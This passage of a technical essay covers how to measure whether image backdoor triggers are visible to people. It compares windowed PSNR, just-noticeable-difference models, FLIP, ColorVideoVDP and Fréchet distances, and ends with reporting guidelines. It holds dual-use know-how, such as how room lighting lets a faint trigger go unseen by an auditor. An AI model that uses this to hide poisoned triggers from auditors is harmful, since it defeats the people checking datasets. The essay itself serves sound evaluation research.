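The simplest change is to report the worst part of the image instead of the average. Averaged over a 224×224 image, a bright 3×3 patch has a better PSNR than a faint grain of 8/255 (39.4 dB against 30.1 dB). If PSNR is instead calculated in 8×8 windows and the lowest value is kept, the patch scores 10.5 dB and the grain still scores 30.1 dB. The patch's score also no longer depends on the size of the image. The only setting to choose is the window size, which should ideally cover a fixed visual angle. However, this method makes PSNR even less accurate for warps. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the worst window scores 9.0 dB, lower than the patch.

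Just-noticeable-difference models estimate, usually from brightness and texture, how much each part of a picture can change before people notice. If the threshold were 3 levels in a clear sky and 12 in grass, a change of 8 levels would be visible in the sky and hidden in the grass. The thresholds apply to the screen, viewing distance and kind of change used to measure them, so thresholds for fine noise may be wrong for a solid square or a warp.

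FLIP (2020) estimates the difference people see when they alternate between two images, so it suits a dataset owner who has both files. It filters out detail too fine to see at a given number of pixels per degree, then compares colours and gives extra weight to edges. *ColorVideoVDP* criticises this kind of filtering for ignoring how sensitivity changes with brightness and how texture hides a pattern.

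Visible-difference predictors model these effects. *ColorVideoVDP*, by Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, first calculates the light that a particular screen would emit for each image. It then separates brightness from colour and coarse patterns from fine ones, estimates how visible the difference is in each, and combines the results into a map and a single score. HDR-VDP-3, an earlier predictor, also models the display and, unlike *ColorVideoVDP*, the scattering of light inside the eye. But it does not model colour vision, so it is a poor choice for a trigger that mainly changes hue.

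*ColorVideoVDP* needs the screen's width, resolution, peak brightness and black level, the viewing distance, and the light in the room. The reflected light is

reflected light = k × E / π,

where E is the room light in lux and k is the reflectivity of the screen, typically 0.01 to 0.05 for a glossy one. In a room with 250 lux and a k of 0.01, the screen reflects 0.8 candelas per square metre. If its black level is 0.2, black areas become five times as bright, and a faint trigger in the shadows loses most of its contrast. The same file can therefore be safe from an auditor beside a window and visible to one in a dark room, a difference that PSNR cannot register.

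The score is in just-objectionable-difference units, which measure lost quality, so a good score doesn't mean that a change is invisible. The developers trained the predictor on distortions such as video compression, rescaling, transmission errors and uneven displays. They warn that it is less accurate when judgements depend strongly on what the picture shows, and that they did not train it to produce accurate maps of where the distortions are. Both limitations could affect how well it compares a patch on a face with one on a wall.

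The two large comparisons of metrics on triggers, by Liu and colleagues and by Tajalli and colleagues, included neither FLIP nor a visible-difference predictor, so they don't show how well these tools work on triggers. To validate the tools, researchers would need viewers to judge patches, noise, warps and colour changes at several strengths on a known screen. A useful tool would give about the same score to every kind of trigger at the strength where people begin to notice it. Researchers could use that score as a cutoff, but they would then have to check it on kinds of trigger they had not used to set it.

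Measures that compare whole sets of images, as FID does, can be badly misleading. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a similar Fréchet distance for their six attacks. NCF had the best (lowest) distance, 147, but people rated its images the least convincing. AdvPP, whose images they rated the most convincing, had the worst distance, 1,865. This may be partly because Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 photographs, compared with about 2,700 for NCF.

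They also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model that newer ones have superseded, as a substitute for human viewers. Rating all 2,966 photographs with it would cost about $4.90. The model gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four attacks, but to only 29% of the AdvPP images, although people on average rated those as modified too. Such a model can save money by rejecting obvious triggers before a human test, but its failure to reject a trigger is weak evidence that people would miss it.

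### What to report

This list combines Tajalli and colleagues' recommendations on trigger setting, resolution, training or test images and attack success with other details that often make scores incomparable:

- the exact claim, and whether viewers had the original, other clean images or neither
- the trigger's strength, size and position
- the resolution of the images, and any resizing before scoring or display
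- whether the scores are for poisoned or triggered images
- the attack success rate and poisoning rate for that same version of the trigger
- the software and version behind each metric, with the range of pixel values, the SSIM window and the LPIPS network
- the median score, the score of the worst 5% of images, and a few of those images
- for human tests, the numbers of viewers and images, the exclusions, the false-alarm rate, d′ with its interval, and any equivalence limit

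A paper should claim only what its test measured. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) do this in *RAID*, which presents a dataset containing images with adversarial noise, for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. With noise limits of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255, the average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, and the average SSIM was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. They write that a lower distance supports a claim of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility", and they decline to call even the weakest noise imperceptible.

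They also publish the standard deviation of each score. For LPIPS at the weakest limit it is 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so some images must have changed much more than others. Researchers who have scored a trigger but not shown it to anyone could likewise report how much the scores vary, as in this example with invented numbers: "On 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images, the median LPIPS (AlexNet) was 0.004, and 5% of images scored above 0.011. We did not test whether people notice the trigger."
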